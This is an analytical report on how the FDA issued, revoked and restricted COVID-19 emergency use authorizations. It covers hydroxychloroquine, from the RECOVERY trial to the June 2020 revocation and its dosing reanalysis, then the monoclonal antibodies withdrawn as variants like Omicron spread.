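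*Statement from the Chief Investigators of the Randomised Evaluation of COVID-19 Therapy* (Horby and Landray, 2020) compared 1,542 patients assigned to hydroxychloroquine with 3,132 assigned to usual care. Within 28 days, 25.7% of the hydroxychloroquine group and 23.5% of the usual-care group had died. The hazard ratio was 1.11 (95% confidence interval 0.98 to 1.26), which means the best estimate was that patients on hydroxychloroquine died at an 11% higher rate, but the data were compatible with anything from a 2% lower rate to a 26% higher one.

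The lower end of the interval mattered most. It corresponds to a 2% cut in a death rate of 23.5%, which would save about one patient in 200, and that was close to the best that supporters of hydroxychloroquine could still hope for. The result did not establish that the drug killed people, since the interval includes 1.0, or no effect.

Follow-up was complete for just over 80% of patients on 5 June, so the figures could still have changed, but they barely did. The journal article, published on 8 October, reported that 421 of 1,561 hydroxychloroquine patients had died (27.0%), compared with 790 of 3,155 on usual care (25.0%). The ratio of the death rates was 1.09, with a confidence interval from 0.97 to 1.23. The top of that interval is well below the registry study's estimate of a one-third increase, even though RECOVERY used a high dose.

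The secondary results were consistent with the result for deaths. Patients on hydroxychloroquine typically stayed in hospital for 16 days, compared with 13 for those on usual care. Among patients not already on a ventilator, 30.7% on hydroxychloroquine went on to need one or died, compared with 26.9% on usual care. Horby and colleagues did not adjust these comparisons for the number of outcomes they tested, so the comparisons are weaker evidence than the result for deaths. Slightly more patients in the hydroxychloroquine group also died from heart problems. But the investigators found no excess of deaths in the first two days, when harm from the large starting dose would most likely have appeared.

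RECOVERY tested the drug in the kind of patient the EUA covered, and its investigators did not rely on the EUA to get their result. The trial could not show whether the drug prevented infection or helped people with mild illness at home. The investigators later used the same system to test other treatments, including the antibody sotrovimab.

### Whether open access slowed American trials

Besides failing to produce good evidence itself, an authorization could make it harder for others to do so, as several former FDA officials had warned. It can draw patients away from trials. It may also lead doctors to give the drug to patients in a trial's comparison group, which makes the two groups more alike and can hide a real effect. In RECOVERY, only 12 patients on usual care (0.4%) took hydroxychloroquine, so this barely affected the comparison.

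RECOVERY would have been hard to match in New York. In a study of 1,376 patients hospitalized there in March and April 2020, 59% received hydroxychloroquine (cited in Horby et al.). That is about 810 people, more than half as many as RECOVERY assigned to the drug. Because doctors had chosen which patients to treat, the study could not settle whether the drug worked.

According to *Assessment of the Temporal Trajectory of Clinical Trials for COVID-19 Interventions*, American researchers registered 0.3 new hydroxychloroquine trials a day in the two months before the EUA and 1.7 a day in the three months after it. This is the best evidence that authorization encourages research. But the French study and President Trump's praise had made the drug famous in the same few weeks, so it's impossible to say how many of the new trials were due to the EUA. Registration is also weak evidence that a trial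 will find enough patients.

Most of the trials enrolled very few patients. *Mortality outcomes with hydroxychloroquine and chloroquine in COVID-19* pooled results from 28 randomized trials with 10,319 patients. RECOVERY and Solidarity supplied 6,569 of them, and the other 26 trials averaged about 144 patients each. RECOVERY's investigators thought they needed 6,000 patients to detect a one-fifth reduction in deaths, so a trial with 144 was far too small to detect a reduction of that size.

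Open access is only one possible reason for this. *Hydroxychloroquine in patients with mainly mild to moderate coronavirus disease 2019* describes a Chinese trial that enrolled just 150 patients, which its investigators blamed on the many other trials that had started at the same time. Simultaneous trials can slow each other's enrollment if each needs its own patients.

ORCHID, the main US government-funded trial in hospitals, also recruited more patients than a pessimist might have expected. By mid-June, it had enrolled more than 400 of a planned 510, even though patients could get the drug without risking a placebo, through either the EUA or off-label prescribing. However, its investigators had designed it to measure how sick patients were after 15 days, and it was far too small to give a clear answer about deaths.

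Researchers who ran trials during the pandemic thought that access to drugs outside trials hurt the trials. *Lessons learned from the conduct of inpatient clinical trials in a pandemic* reports that the use of unproven drugs made some patients reluctant to join trials, and that patients and even doctors often confused EUAs and expanded access programs with trials. According to *COVID-19 prevention and treatment*, recruitment became harder both when officials recommended drugs prematurely and when regulators said prematurely that the drugs did not work. These are judgments by people close to the problem, and neither paper measures how many patients the trials lost.

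Widespread use of hydroxychloroquine probably slowed American trials, but it is hard to attribute much of this to the EUA. Off-label prescribing had soared before the FDA acted, and revoking or refusing the EUA would not have stopped it.

Convalescent plasma is a better test, because doctors could not prescribe it off-label. It is the liquid part of blood donated by people who have recovered from COVID-19, and it contains their antibodies. From early in the pandemic, American hospitals could give it through a national expanded access program. The organizers planned for 5,000 patients and enrolled 105,717 (Gustafson, Patel and colleagues, 2022, *Estimated Clinical Trial Capacity of Sites Participating in the COVID-19 Convalescent Plasma*). The FDA then issued an EUA for plasma on 23 August 2020. If one in twenty of the program's patients had joined a randomized trial instead, that trial would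 have been larger than RECOVERY's hydroxychloroquine comparison.

Supporters of convalescent plasma dispute that access to it held back research. *The emergency use authorization for COVID‐19 convalescent plasma reduced mortality* (Paneth, Casadevall and Joyner, 2023) counted two randomized trials of plasma before the EUA and 18 between the EUA and September 2021, and concluded that EUAs encourage trials by drawing attention to promising treatments. But the period after the EUA was about twice as long as the part of the pandemic before it, and trials take months to organize, so the number would probably have risen anyway. The count also leaves out the access program, which had been giving patients plasma outside trials for months before the EUA.

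Their stronger argument is that some patients had no trial to join. *Access to and safety of COVID-19 convalescent plasma in the United States*, a report on the program, describes an urgent need for treatments while researchers were still setting up trials. In April 2020, a patient in a hospital with no trial could get plasma only through the program. It would be harsh to refuse such a patient for the sake of a trial that did not exist.

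Gustafson and colleagues ask whether the hospitals in the program lacked the capacity to run trials, or whether easy access discouraged them from starting any. The two explanations overlap, because how much capacity a hospital needs depends on the trial. Hospitals in the program were already enrolling patients through a central website and giving them plasma. The RECOVERY trial, which began testing plasma on 26 May, required little more than that besides random assignment and one follow-up form. Many of the American hospitals could probably have joined a trial that simple if someone had offered them one in April.

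## Deciding to revoke: hydroxychloroquine in June 2020

Denise Hinton, the FDA chief scientist who had signed the hydroxychloroquine EUA, signed the letter revoking it on 15 June 2020. BARDA, which had requested the authorization in March, requested the revocation the same day. Asked whether it had waited for BARDA, the FDA wrote that it had been reviewing the evidence continuously and that the matching dates showed the two agencies agreed. The statute does not require anyone to request a revocation.

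The FDA found that hydroxychloroquine and chloroquine now failed both parts of the EUA test. It was no longer reasonable to believe that they might work against COVID-19, or that their benefits outweighed their risks. A memorandum attached to the letter gave four grounds:

- the suggested doses were unlikely to have an antiviral effect;
- later studies had not consistently replicated the early reports that patients on the drugs stopped shedding virus sooner;
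- US treatment guidelines did not recommend the drugs for hospital patients outside a trial;
- RECOVERY, a large randomized trial, had found no benefit.

The FDA also cited reports of harm to the heart and blood.

### Why the dose was too low

The dosing argument depends on the EC50, the concentration of a drug that produces half of its maximum effect. *In Vitro Antiviral Activity and Projection of Optimized Dosing Design of Hydroxychloroquine* (Yao, Ye and colleagues, 2020) reports an EC50 of 0.72 micromolar (µM), a unit for the number of drug molecules per liter, measured by adding hydroxychloroquine to infected cells in a dish. The paper also uses a computer model of the body, which predicts that the drug's concentration in a patient's lungs would be 21 to 169 times the EC50, depending on the dosing schedule. The FDA relied partly on this model when it chose the EUA's dose.

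On 6 May the FDA's antiviral division asked the agency's pharmacologists to check the dose. Nine days later, in their *Office of Clinical Pharmacology Consult Review* (2020), Bergman, Fan and colleagues concluded that the model had compared a predicted lung concentration that included drug trapped inside cells with an EC50 that measured only the drug in the fluid around them. Hydroxychloroquine enters cells easily, but in acidic compartments such as lysosomes, where cells break down waste, it picks up an electric charge and cannot easily leave. Its concentration inside cells can therefore be up to 1,000 times higher than outside. The cells in the dish were trapping the drug too, so they contained far more than the EC50 of 0.72 µM when the virus was half blocked.

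A fair comparison uses the drug concentration outside the cells, both in the lungs and in the dish. Nobody had measured this in human lungs, but it should be close to the concentration of free drug in plasma, the liquid part of blood. Free drug is not bound to proteins, so it can move between the blood and the tissues. One could also compare the concentrations inside the cells, but the EC50 would then be much higher as well, and the ratio would still be low.

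The FDA's published figures allow a worked example. For a schedule with the EUA's daily totals, 800 mg and then 400 mg, split into two doses a day, the model predicted about 0.29 µM of hydroxychloroquine in plasma on day five, just before the next dose. About half of that is free, or 0.145 µM. Dividing by the EC50 gives:

0.145 µM ÷ 0.72 µM ≈ 0.20

So patients would have had about a fifth of the concentration that blocked 50% of the virus in the dish (the EC50). Another laboratory had reported an EC50 of 4.51 µM, and patients would have had about 3% of that. In Yao and colleagues' experiment, blocking 90% of the virus took 10 µM, roughly 70 times the level predicted in patients.

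If blood levels rise in proportion to the dose, a patient would need about 2,000 mg a day just to reach the lower EC50. The pharmacologists did not consider a large increase safe, because hydroxychloroquine can disturb the heart rhythm, especially alongside other drugs that do the same. Doctors could not quickly reverse an overdose either, because the body takes about 30 to 60 days to clear half of a dose, according to the FDA's April safety warning (2020). Ordinary doses work against malaria because the drugs are more than 20 times as potent against the malaria parasite as against the virus, according to *What makes (hydroxy)chloroquine ineffective against COVID-19*.

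The calculation has two weak points. It assumes that human lung cells trap about as much of the drug as the cells in the dish did. It also covers only direct effects on the virus, but hydroxychloroquine reduces immune activity too, which is why doctors prescribe it for lupus. Bergman and colleagues acknowledged that this effect might help some COVID-19 patients but noted that it might harm others.

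*COVID-19/SARS-CoV-2 Infection*, a paper on drugs that become trapped in lysosomes, argued that their build-up in the airways and lungs should protect against the virus. A hamster experiment counts against this. *Favipiravir at high doses has potent antiviral activity in SARS-CoV-2−infected hamsters* estimated that the animals' lungs contained about 90 µM of hydroxychloroquine in total, well above any published EC50, while their plasma contained only about 0.3 µM. Hydroxychloroquine had no effect on the virus, as the FDA's method would predict.

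### Whether patients cleared the virus sooner

In March, the FDA had relied on a French study and a Chinese report in which patients on these drugs seemed to clear the virus faster. By June it had a table of eight newer studies. It considered a Chinese randomized trial led by Wei Tang the best of them.

*Hydroxychloroquine in patients with mainly mild to moderate coronavirus disease 2019* describes how 16 treatment centers enrolled 150 hospital patients between 11 and 29 February 2020. All received standard care, and half also received hydroxychloroquine, at 1,200 mg a day for three days and then 800 mg a day for the rest of a two- or three-week course. The main outcome was whether patients tested negative for the virus within 28 days. An estimated 85.4% of the hydroxychloroquine group did, compared with 81.3% of the others, a difference that chance could easily produce. The typical patient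 took eight days to test negative with the drug and seven without it. Adverse events occurred in 30% of patients who took hydroxychloroquine and about 9% of those who didn't.

These patients took at least twice the EUA's daily dose, so underdosing is unlikely to explain the result. Timing is a bigger problem, because patients joined the trial on average more than 16 days after their symptoms began, when many were about to clear the virus anyway. The trial was therefore a weak test of early treatment, but the EUA covered hospital patients, who had often been ill for some time too.

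The other seven studies had mixed results. In one, patients on chloroquine typically tested negative after three days, compared with nine days for patients treated earlier without it, but the researchers analyzed only the 197 of 233 chloroquine patients who completed the study. In another, patients took 17 days to test negative on hydroxychloroquine and 10 days without it. The only other randomized trial had 22 patients and compared chloroquine with a different antiviral treatment, not with standard care.

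The FDA's table also left out some negative results. *SARS-CoV-2, ACE2, and Hydroxychloroquine* lists a randomized trial of 30 patients in Shanghai, in which slightly fewer patients tested negative after a week with hydroxychloroquine than without it. In Paris, eight of ten patients given hydroxychloroquine and azithromycin, the combination that had looked best in the French study, still tested positive after five or six days. Both studies were too small to prove much, as were the ones the FDA had relied on in March.

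### Guidelines, RECOVERY and the drugs' risks

The US had no national treatment guidelines for COVID-19 in March. On 11 April the Infectious Diseases Society of America recommended hydroxychloroquine for hospital patients only in trials, and rated the supporting evidence as very weak. The National Institutes of Health (NIH) published guidelines on 21 April and revised them on 11 June to recommend against using the drugs outside trials.

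Like the foreign guidelines the FDA had cited in March, these added little to the studies they were based on. The NIH revised its advice six days after RECOVERY announced its result, probably at least partly in response.

RECOVERY provided much stronger evidence. Its investigators sent preliminary results to Woodcock at the FDA on 10 June, and the agency acted without waiting for a journal article. In the memorandum, the agency called the results "persuasive evidence of a lack of benefit" in hospital patients. By 28 May the FDA already had the dosing analysis, the Tang trial and the first guidelines, but it had left the EUA in place, so those three grounds were apparently not enough on their own.

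The FDA also pointed out that the standard for an EUA is stricter than the standard for continuing a trial. Researchers can ethically continue a trial while they are unsure whether a treatment helps, so the FDA could revoke the EUA while other hydroxychloroquine trials continued.

The evidence about risk had changed less. The FDA already knew in March that the drugs could disturb the heart rhythm. In May its reviewers found that 75 of the 109 COVID-19 patients with reported serious heart problems had also taken azithromycin. They found 11 studies that compared treated and untreated patients, but only one had examined heart safety. In that study, cardiac arrest was more common among patients who took hydroxychloroquine with azithromycin than among those who took neither, but doctors had chosen whom to treat. In BARDA's survey of patients treated under the EUA, doctors reported dangerous heart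 rhythms in only 6 of the 1,762 who took hydroxychloroquine.

The blood disorder methemoglobinemia was a newer concern. Besides the four cases in the FDA's safety review, doctors at one institution had described three in critically ill COVID-19 patients. These cases were too few to show how common the disorder was.

So the FDA revoked the EUA because its estimate of the benefit had fallen sharply, not because it had discovered that hydroxychloroquine was far more dangerous than it had thought. Without a benefit, even a small risk of a fatal heart rhythm is too much. When the FDA was asked whether it had revoked the EUA over safety, it began its answer with the drugs' lack of effectiveness.

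### What the FDA could have known in March

The FDA's pharmacologists needed no new data to reanalyze the dosing. Yao and colleagues published their paper on 9 March, 19 days before the EUA, and the pharmacologists later used the paper's own EC50 and plasma predictions to show what was wrong with its conclusion. If the FDA had asked them for this reanalysis in March, they could probably have found the mistake before the EUA was issued.

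Even so, they might not have stopped the EUA, because the standard for issuing one was low and the drugs might still have helped by acting on the immune system. But the main reason to expect an antiviral effect would have been gone.

Earlier research also gave reasons for doubt. According to *COVID-19 Pneumonia in Patients on Chronic Hydroxychloroquine Therapy*, chloroquine had worked well in cell culture against influenza and the virus that caused the 2003 SARS epidemic, but not consistently in animals. A randomized trial had found that it did not prevent influenza in people. The day after the FDA issued the EUA, Luciana Borio, a former FDA chief scientist, objected that there was a "total lack of scientific evidence" that the drugs helped, as RAPS's *FDA EUA allows states to receive unapproved COVID* reported. The FDA's own reviewers described the data as "minimal" in a March review that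 BuzzFeed News sued to obtain, according to BioCentury's *Documents show minimal data supported FDA's authorization of malaria drugs for COVID-19* (2020).

The results of the two randomized trials were new. Tang's team had enrolled all its patients in February, but the *BMJ* did not publish the results until 14 May. RECOVERY had barely begun in March.

### From warning to revocation

The FDA revoked the EUA 79 days after issuing it.

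| Date in 2020 | Days since the EUA | Event |
|---|---|---|
| 28 March | 0 | The FDA issues the EUA |
| 24 April | 27 | The FDA warns about heart rhythm problems |
| 6 May | 39 | The antiviral division asks for a dosing review |
| 14 May | 47 | The *BMJ* publishes the Tang trial |
| 15 May | 48 | FDA pharmacologists finish the dosing review |
| 19 May | 52 | FDA reviewers finish the review of adverse events |
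| 28 May | 61 | FDA reviewers finish the review of observational studies |
| 5 June | 69 | RECOVERY announces its result |
| 10 June | 74 | RECOVERY's investigators send their data to the FDA |
| 15 June | 79 | The FDA revokes the EUA |

Critics can fairly ask why the FDA took 52 days to act after its own safety warning. CHEManager (2020), a chemical industry news outlet, reported that observers had seen Commissioner Hahn as reluctant to end the EUA. The dosing review makes the delay look worse, because FDA staff had already published its main argument in a journal article, *Connecting hydroxychloroquine in vitro antiviral activity to in vivo concentration* (Fan, Zhang and colleagues, 2020). A literature database dates the article to 21 May, which means the FDA continued to authorize the dose for more than three weeks after its own scientists had publicly called it unlikely to work.

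The warning is weaker evidence of delay than it sounds, because the FDA was mainly worried about prescriptions for people at home. It was telling doctors to stay within the EUA's limits, not announcing that the EUA had failed.

The main defense of the wait, given in the memorandum, is that only randomized trials could show whether the drugs helped hospital patients. Revoking the EUA in mid-May would have meant relying on a calculation with uncertain assumptions and a trial too small to measure deaths. Supporters of the drug could have replied that nobody had shown it didn't work. Revoking it in the last week of May would have been even riskier, because the FDA could easily have cited the Surgisphere registry study and looked foolish when it was retracted days later. FDA reviewers had assessed that study in an addendum to their review of observational studies, and the FDA dropped it from the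 memorandum after the retraction.

This defense justifies waiting to revoke the EUA better than it justifies doing nothing in the meantime. The FDA could have narrowed the EUA in May, for example by excluding patients who were also taking azithromycin, without first proving that hydroxychloroquine was useless. Nobody knows how many patients this would have protected.

The FDA revoked the EUA ten days after RECOVERY announced its result and five days after receiving the data. Citeline's *Hydroxychloroquine EUA Is First Rx Victim Of Hahn's 'Move Fast, Course Correct'* treated the revocation as an example of the commissioner's stated policy of acting fast and changing course when new data arrived, though that description fits the FDA's actions in June better than those in May.

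### What later trials found

The NIH stopped ORCHID, its own trial of hydroxychloroquine in hospital patients, within a week of the revocation. InpharmD's *Can you summarize the latest data and news regarding hydroxychloroquine?* cites the NIH's announcement of 20 June. ORCHID enrolled 479 patients, and neither they nor their doctors knew who was taking a placebo. Within 28 days, 10.4% of the hydroxychloroquine group and 10.6% of the placebo group had died. The trial's main outcome, patients' condition after two weeks, was also about the same in both groups.

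The WHO's Solidarity trial reached a similar conclusion. In that trial, 104 of 947 patients on hydroxychloroquine died, compared with 84 of 906 on usual care, a difference that could be due to chance. The analysis that pooled 28 randomized trials found that the odds of death were 11% higher on hydroxychloroquine, with a 95% confidence interval from 2% to 20%. Most of those patients came from RECOVERY and Solidarity, which both used high doses, so the small increase may not apply to the EUA's lower dose.

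Trials outside hospitals were slightly more encouraging. In one that the FDA cited in its memorandum, 821 people took hydroxychloroquine or a placebo after contact with an infected person. About 12% of the hydroxychloroquine group became ill, compared with 14% on placebo. In a trial of 491 people with early symptoms, 24% of those on the drug still had symptoms after two weeks, compared with 30% on placebo. Neither difference was statistically significant.

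The best result for hydroxychloroquine was published in 2024 and came from COPCOV, a prevention trial with more than 4,600 participants. In the trial, 10.3% of people taking the drug developed symptomatic COVID-19, compared with 12.2% on placebo, which is borderline evidence of a small benefit. If the benefit is real, the dosing reanalysis was incomplete, since a drug that never reaches a useful concentration should not prevent any infections.

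### The scientific case against revocation

Supporters of hydroxychloroquine reasonably argued that it might work if given early, since antiviral drugs usually work best before the virus has multiplied and the immune response has started to damage the lungs. RECOVERY could not test this because its patients were already in hospital. But the EUA also covered only hospitalized patients, so the argument was a case for more outpatient trials, which the revocation did not stop, and not for keeping the EUA.

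They also argued that RECOVERY had used too high a dose and that the drug's toxicity might have hidden a benefit. The lack of extra deaths in the trial's first two days was evidence against this. ORCHID provided more direct evidence, because its patients took the daily doses the EUA suggested and still did no better than patients on placebo. But its results came after the revocation, so in June the objection still had some force.

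Some clinical studies favored the drug. *Research Progress of Chloroquine and Hydroxychloroquine on the COVID-19* describes a Chinese trial of 62 patients, who received either 400 mg of hydroxychloroquine a day for five days or standard care alone. Lung scans improved in 25 of the 31 patients on the drug and 17 of the 31 without it. The trial was randomized and used a modest dose, but it was tiny and measured scans rather than survival. RECOVERY's hydroxychloroquine comparison had about 75 times as many patients.

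The most striking numbers came from the Henry Ford hospitals in Detroit in July 2020, two weeks after the revocation. Among 2,541 patients there, 13.5% of those who received hydroxychloroquine alone died, compared with 26.4% of those who received neither hydroxychloroquine nor azithromycin. These figures don't show that revoking the EUA was a mistake, because doctors had chosen who received the drug and had also given steroids to far more of the treated patients. RECOVERY had just shown that one steroid, dexamethasone, can save lives. If hydroxychloroquine halved deaths, RECOVERY, Solidarity or ORCHID would also have shown a large benefit, and none of them did.

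## Restricting antibody treatments as variants spread

Unlike hydroxychloroquine, which never worked for hospital patients with COVID-19, the antibody products mostly worked when the FDA authorized them and failed later because the virus changed. Between April 2021 and January 2023, the FDA ended the use of six of them. A new variant could become dominant nationwide within weeks, too fast for a new clinical trial, so the agency relied on laboratory tests and estimates of which variants were spreading.

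A monoclonal antibody binds to a small patch of the spike protein, which the virus uses to attach to human cells. The binding depends on many weak contacts between the antibody and the amino acids in that patch. A mutation can swap one amino acid for another and break some of those contacts. If the altered spike can still attach to cells, the virus spreads as before and the antibody no longer stops it. A single swap can be enough to cause this. *Sotrovimab versus usual care in patients admitted to hospital with COVID-19 (RECOVERY)*, by Abani, Abbas and colleagues (2025), reports that the mutation K356T, which changes the spike's 356th amino acid from lysine to threonine, makes the virus highly resistant to the antibody sotrovimab.

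Drug companies tried two defenses against new variants. Some combined two antibodies, so that a variant had to escape both. The developers of sotrovimab targeted a part of the virus that seldom changes, using an antibody from a patient who had recovered from the 2003 SARS virus. Both defenses worked for a while, but Omicron, which emerged in late 2021, had unusually many mutations. The FDA listed one key change in the spike protein of the Alpha variant, two for Delta and 15 for BA.1, the first Omicron variant to dominate.

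### Measuring the loss in the laboratory

In a neutralization test, technicians mix a fixed amount of virus with different concentrations of an antibody, add the mixtures to cells, and count how many cells become infected. They then calculate the EC50, the antibody concentration that blocks half of the infections. The loss of potency against a variant is its EC50 divided by that of the original virus. For sotrovimab, the EC50 was about 62 nanograms per milliliter (ng/mL) against the original virus and about 970 ng/mL against the Omicron variant BA.2, a 16-fold loss.

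Laboratories can run the test with live virus or with a pseudovirus, a harmless particle that carries the variant's spike. A pseudovirus is safer and quicker to make, so its results usually come first. The FDA added a pseudovirus result for sotrovimab and BA.2 to the drug's fact sheet on 23 February 2022, and the manufacturer GSK supplied live-virus results on 17 March that agreed closely with it.

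An antibody may still work after a 16-fold loss of potency if the dose is high enough. A dose that gave patients 1,000 times the original EC50 still gives them about 60 times the new one, while a dose that gave them only 20 times the original leaves them barely above the new one. The FDA therefore also compared the EC50 with the amount of antibody in patients' bodies. A variant is susceptible if the antibody still neutralizes it at the concentrations patients reach, and resistant otherwise.

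### Adding the share of each variant

Doctors had no test that could quickly show which variant a patient had, so they had to choose treatments based on the variants circulating in the area. An antibody's average benefit therefore depended on the share of infections that were still susceptible to it.

Suppose, using an invented number, that doctors must treat 20 high-risk patients with an antibody to prevent one hospitalization when every infection is susceptible. If the antibody does nothing against resistant variants, and all variants are equally dangerous, that number becomes 20 divided by the share of infections that are susceptible.

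| Susceptible share of infections | Patients treated to prevent one hospitalization | Hospitalizations prevented per 1,000 patients |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 20 | 50 |
| 80% | 25 | 40 |
| 50% | 40 | 25 |
| 10% | 200 | 5 |
| 1% | 2,000 | 0.5 |

At 50%, the antibody still does half as much good as before, which could easily justify a small risk of an infusion reaction. But if doctors have another drug that works against every variant, giving those 1,000 patients the antibody instead would lead to 25 hospitalizations that the other drug would have prevented. When to stop using the antibody therefore depends heavily on which other treatments are available.

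Surveillance data were also out of date by the time they were available, because laboratories took weeks to collect and sequence samples. In March 2022, the newest sequencing results from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) showed that BA.2 caused 12.6% of US infections in the week ending 5 March. The CDC's Nowcast, a model that projects recent trends forward, estimated 34.9% for the week ending 19 March, with a prediction interval of 29.6% to 40.4%. The FDA used the Nowcast. If the agency had waited for sequencing, its data would have been roughly two weeks behind a fast-spreading variant.

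### Bamlanivimab, alone and in combination

Bamlanivimab was the first antibody treatment to fail. FDA reviewers had asked its manufacturer, Eli Lilly, to test it against mutations found in several new variants, and the FDA concluded from the pseudovirus results that the antibody would probably lose activity against some of them.

The FDA first responded on 18 March 2021 by adding variant data to the fact sheets for all three antibody treatments then authorized. It told doctors to consider how common resistant variants were in their area, where such data existed. This left a difficult judgment to individual doctors, many of whom would have had no good local figures.

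The FDA revoked the EUA for bamlanivimab used alone 29 days later, on 16 April. The FDA's *Coronavirus (COVID-19) Update* reported that variants expected to resist the drug had risen from about 5% of sequenced viruses in mid-January to about 20% in mid-March. Around 80% of infections were therefore still susceptible, and in the illustration above doctors would need to treat 25 patients instead of 20. Two antibody combinations were authorized for the same patients, and the FDA considered both still appropriate. Without those substitutes, the increase in resistance would have been a weak reason to withdraw the drug.

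One of those combinations was bamlanivimab with a second Lilly antibody, etesevimab. It soon worked less well against the Beta and Gamma variants, first identified in South Africa and Brazil. In May 2021 the government began pausing shipments to any state where Beta and Gamma together exceeded 10% of infections, according to the FDA. ABC News (2021) named eight affected states, including California, Florida and Illinois. The Indian Health Service's *Pause in Distribution and Utilization of Bamlanivimab/Etesevimab* (2021) reported that the government extended the pause to the whole country on 25 June, when the two variants exceeded 11% of infections nationally. The FDA recommended that doctors use REGEN-COV or sotrovimab instead, but it did not restrict the combination's EUA, which remained in force.

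Then the Delta variant displaced Beta and Gamma. In laboratory tests the combination still neutralized Delta, so on 27 August the government resumed shipments to states where resistant variants made up no more than 5% of infections. It had stopped shipments above 10%, and the gap between the two thresholds was sensible because it would keep a state from switching back and forth with every small change in the estimates. The resumption was also good evidence for keeping the EUA, since Lilly would have needed a new one two months later if the FDA had revoked it in June.

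### The Omicron delay

Omicron made the Lilly combination and REGEN-COV ineffective at about the same time, and the FDA restricted both on 24 January 2022. It revised REGEN-COV's EUA to exclude use in any region where infection was likely to come from a resistant variant, and said this then applied to every US region. The FDA cited a CDC estimate that Omicron accounted for more than 99% of US cases as of 15 January.

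The length of the FDA's delay depends on when one starts counting. It was six to seven weeks from the second week of December 2021, when laboratories began posting results on Omicron and these antibodies. US agency documents give a later but firmer starting point. The FDA's *CDER Scientific Review Documents Supporting Emergency Use Authorizations* lists changes to the EUA or labeling of the Lilly combination, REGEN-COV and sotrovimab on 22 December, presumably to add data on Omicron. The next day, the NIH's treatment guidelines panel warned that it expected Omicron to be much less susceptible to several antibodies, according to NTD's *FDA Restricts Use of 2 Monoclonal Antibody Treatments*. The FDA acted 32 or 33 days after these dates.

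The FDA had some reason to wait in December. Delta was still infecting people, and both treatments worked against it. Sotrovimab still worked against BA.1 but was in short supply, and the antiviral pills Paxlovid and molnupiravir had only just received their EUAs. For a patient who could get nothing else, an antibody with a one-in-three chance of working against their variant was better than no treatment.

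This argument was much weaker by January. The NIH recommended against both treatments that month, partly because doctors couldn't identify the few remaining non-Omicron infections. Yet the government distributed nearly 110,000 doses in the second and third weeks of January, according to Fierce Pharma's *FDA bans Lilly, Regeneron antibody use in COVID-19 patients infected by omicron*. If treating 20 patients with susceptible infections prevented one hospitalization, an illustrative rate, that many doses would prevent 5,500 hospitalizations if every infection were susceptible and 55 if only 1% were.

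These figures overstate the harm from the delay, since there were not enough effective drugs to replace 110,000 doses. But nurses and infusion clinics spent time on treatments that almost certainly did nothing, and some patients who thought they had been treated may not have looked for a drug that worked. Regional limits would have let the FDA stop use where Omicron was dominant while Delta patients elsewhere kept their treatment.

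### Sotrovimab, bebtelovimab and Evusheld

The FDA responded much faster to BA.2. On 23 February 2022, while BA.2 was still uncommon in the United States, the FDA added the same kind of regional limit to sotrovimab's EUA. The limit had little immediate effect, but it allowed the FDA to stop the drug's use in a region by updating a list on its website.

It used the list on 25 March, eight days after GSK supplied the live-virus data. Sotrovimab was no longer authorized in New England, New York, New Jersey, Puerto Rico and the US Virgin Islands, where the CDC estimated that BA.2 caused more than half of cases (FDA, 2022). The government halted shipments to those places at the same time, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *US limits sotrovimab shipments over BA.2 ineffectiveness*. About a week later the FDA excluded three more of the health department's regions, which covered much of the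 Midwest and the West (American Hospital Association, 2022). On 5 April BA.2 passed 50% of cases in every region and the FDA ended use nationwide, according to American Pharmaceutical Review's *FDA Updates Sotrovimab Emergency Use Authorization* (2022). The government then stopped shipments to the rest of the country, according to the American Hospital Association's *HHS pauses sotrovimab distribution to all regions* (2022).

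The 50% threshold follows from the EUA's wording, since an infection is "likely" to come from a resistant variant when more than half of local infections do. This made the rule easy to apply and explain, but the threshold has no medical significance of its own, because a patient's prospects barely change when the resistant share rises from 49% to 51%.

The FDA authorized bebtelovimab in February 2022 and expected it to work against BA.2. On 30 November 2022, the agency ended the antibody's use nationwide because it did not expect the treatment to work against the Omicron variants BQ.1 and BQ.1.1. Together these variants made up 57% of cases, according to FDAnews' *FDA Withdraws Authorization for Last Remaining COVID-19 Monoclonal Antibody Treatment*.

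This decision is harder to defend than the one on bamlanivimab. The EUA covered only patients for whom other authorized or approved treatments were not possible, and 43% of infections were still susceptible. In the illustration, doctors would need to treat about 47 of these patients to prevent one hospitalization, still a substantial benefit. The FDA considered Paxlovid and remdesivir effective against the new variants. But many patients can't take Paxlovid with their other medicines, and remdesivir requires an infusion on three consecutive days. In its sotrovimab fact sheet, the FDA had called remdesivir an inadequate alternative for that reason. A stronger argument for the decision is that BQ.1 and BQ.1.1 were still spreading, so the susceptible share would probably have been much smaller within weeks.

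The FDA waited longer with Evusheld, an antibody combination given to prevent infection in people who could not rely on vaccines, mainly because they had weak immune systems. It stopped authorizing use on 26 January 2023, when resistant variants were causing more than 90% of infections. Becker's Hospital Review's *FDA yanks Evusheld’s authorization* noted that it had been the only drug authorized for prevention before exposure. Because there was no substitute, even a small chance of protection justified keeping the authorization for longer. Evusheld's protection also lasted for months, so a patient could encounter several variants before it wore off.

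### Setting the threshold in advance

The FDA authorized pemivibart (Pemgarda), a preventive antibody, on 22 March 2024 for people with moderately or severely weakened immune systems. On 26 August, the FDA (2024) revised the EUA to permit use only while variants with "substantially reduced susceptibility" to it made up no more than 90% of infections nationally.

A fixed threshold tells doctors and the manufacturer in advance what will end the drug's use, but someone still has to decide which variants count as resistant. The FDA faced that decision immediately. In August, the variant KP.3.1.1 accounted for about 37% of infections, and early results from outside laboratories suggested that it might largely escape pemivibart. The FDA added a warning to the fact sheet but kept the drug in use.

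A month later the FDA dropped the warning. In the test it relied on, pemivibart's EC50 was 239 ng/mL against KP.3.1.1 and 75 ng/mL against JN.1, the dominant variant when the FDA authorized the drug. Despite this 3.2-fold loss of potency, the FDA judged that the drug would probably retain enough activity. The KP.3.1.1 measurement was noisy, with a standard deviation of 141 ng/mL.

The outside laboratories may have got different results because they used different cells, viruses or incubation times. Some had also made their own copies of the antibody, which may have differed slightly from the commercial drug. The FDA preferred to keep using one test, run by Monogram Biosciences, because it had originally used that test to judge whether pemivibart should work. To make that judgment, the agency divided the concentration of antibody in patients' blood by the EC50 and compared the result with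 the same ratio for older antibodies that had prevented COVID-19 in trials. The comparison can be very inaccurate if the EC50s for the old and new antibodies come from different tests.

This makes the FDA's decisions consistent, but it doesn't show that the chosen test predicts protection best. The Medical Letter, a publication that reviews drugs for doctors, reported that the FDA had not required clinical evidence that pemivibart prevented COVID-19. The agency relied instead on a trial that measured antibody levels in 306 adults. Those levels met the trial's criteria in a live-virus test but not in a pseudovirus test, the same type as Monogram's.

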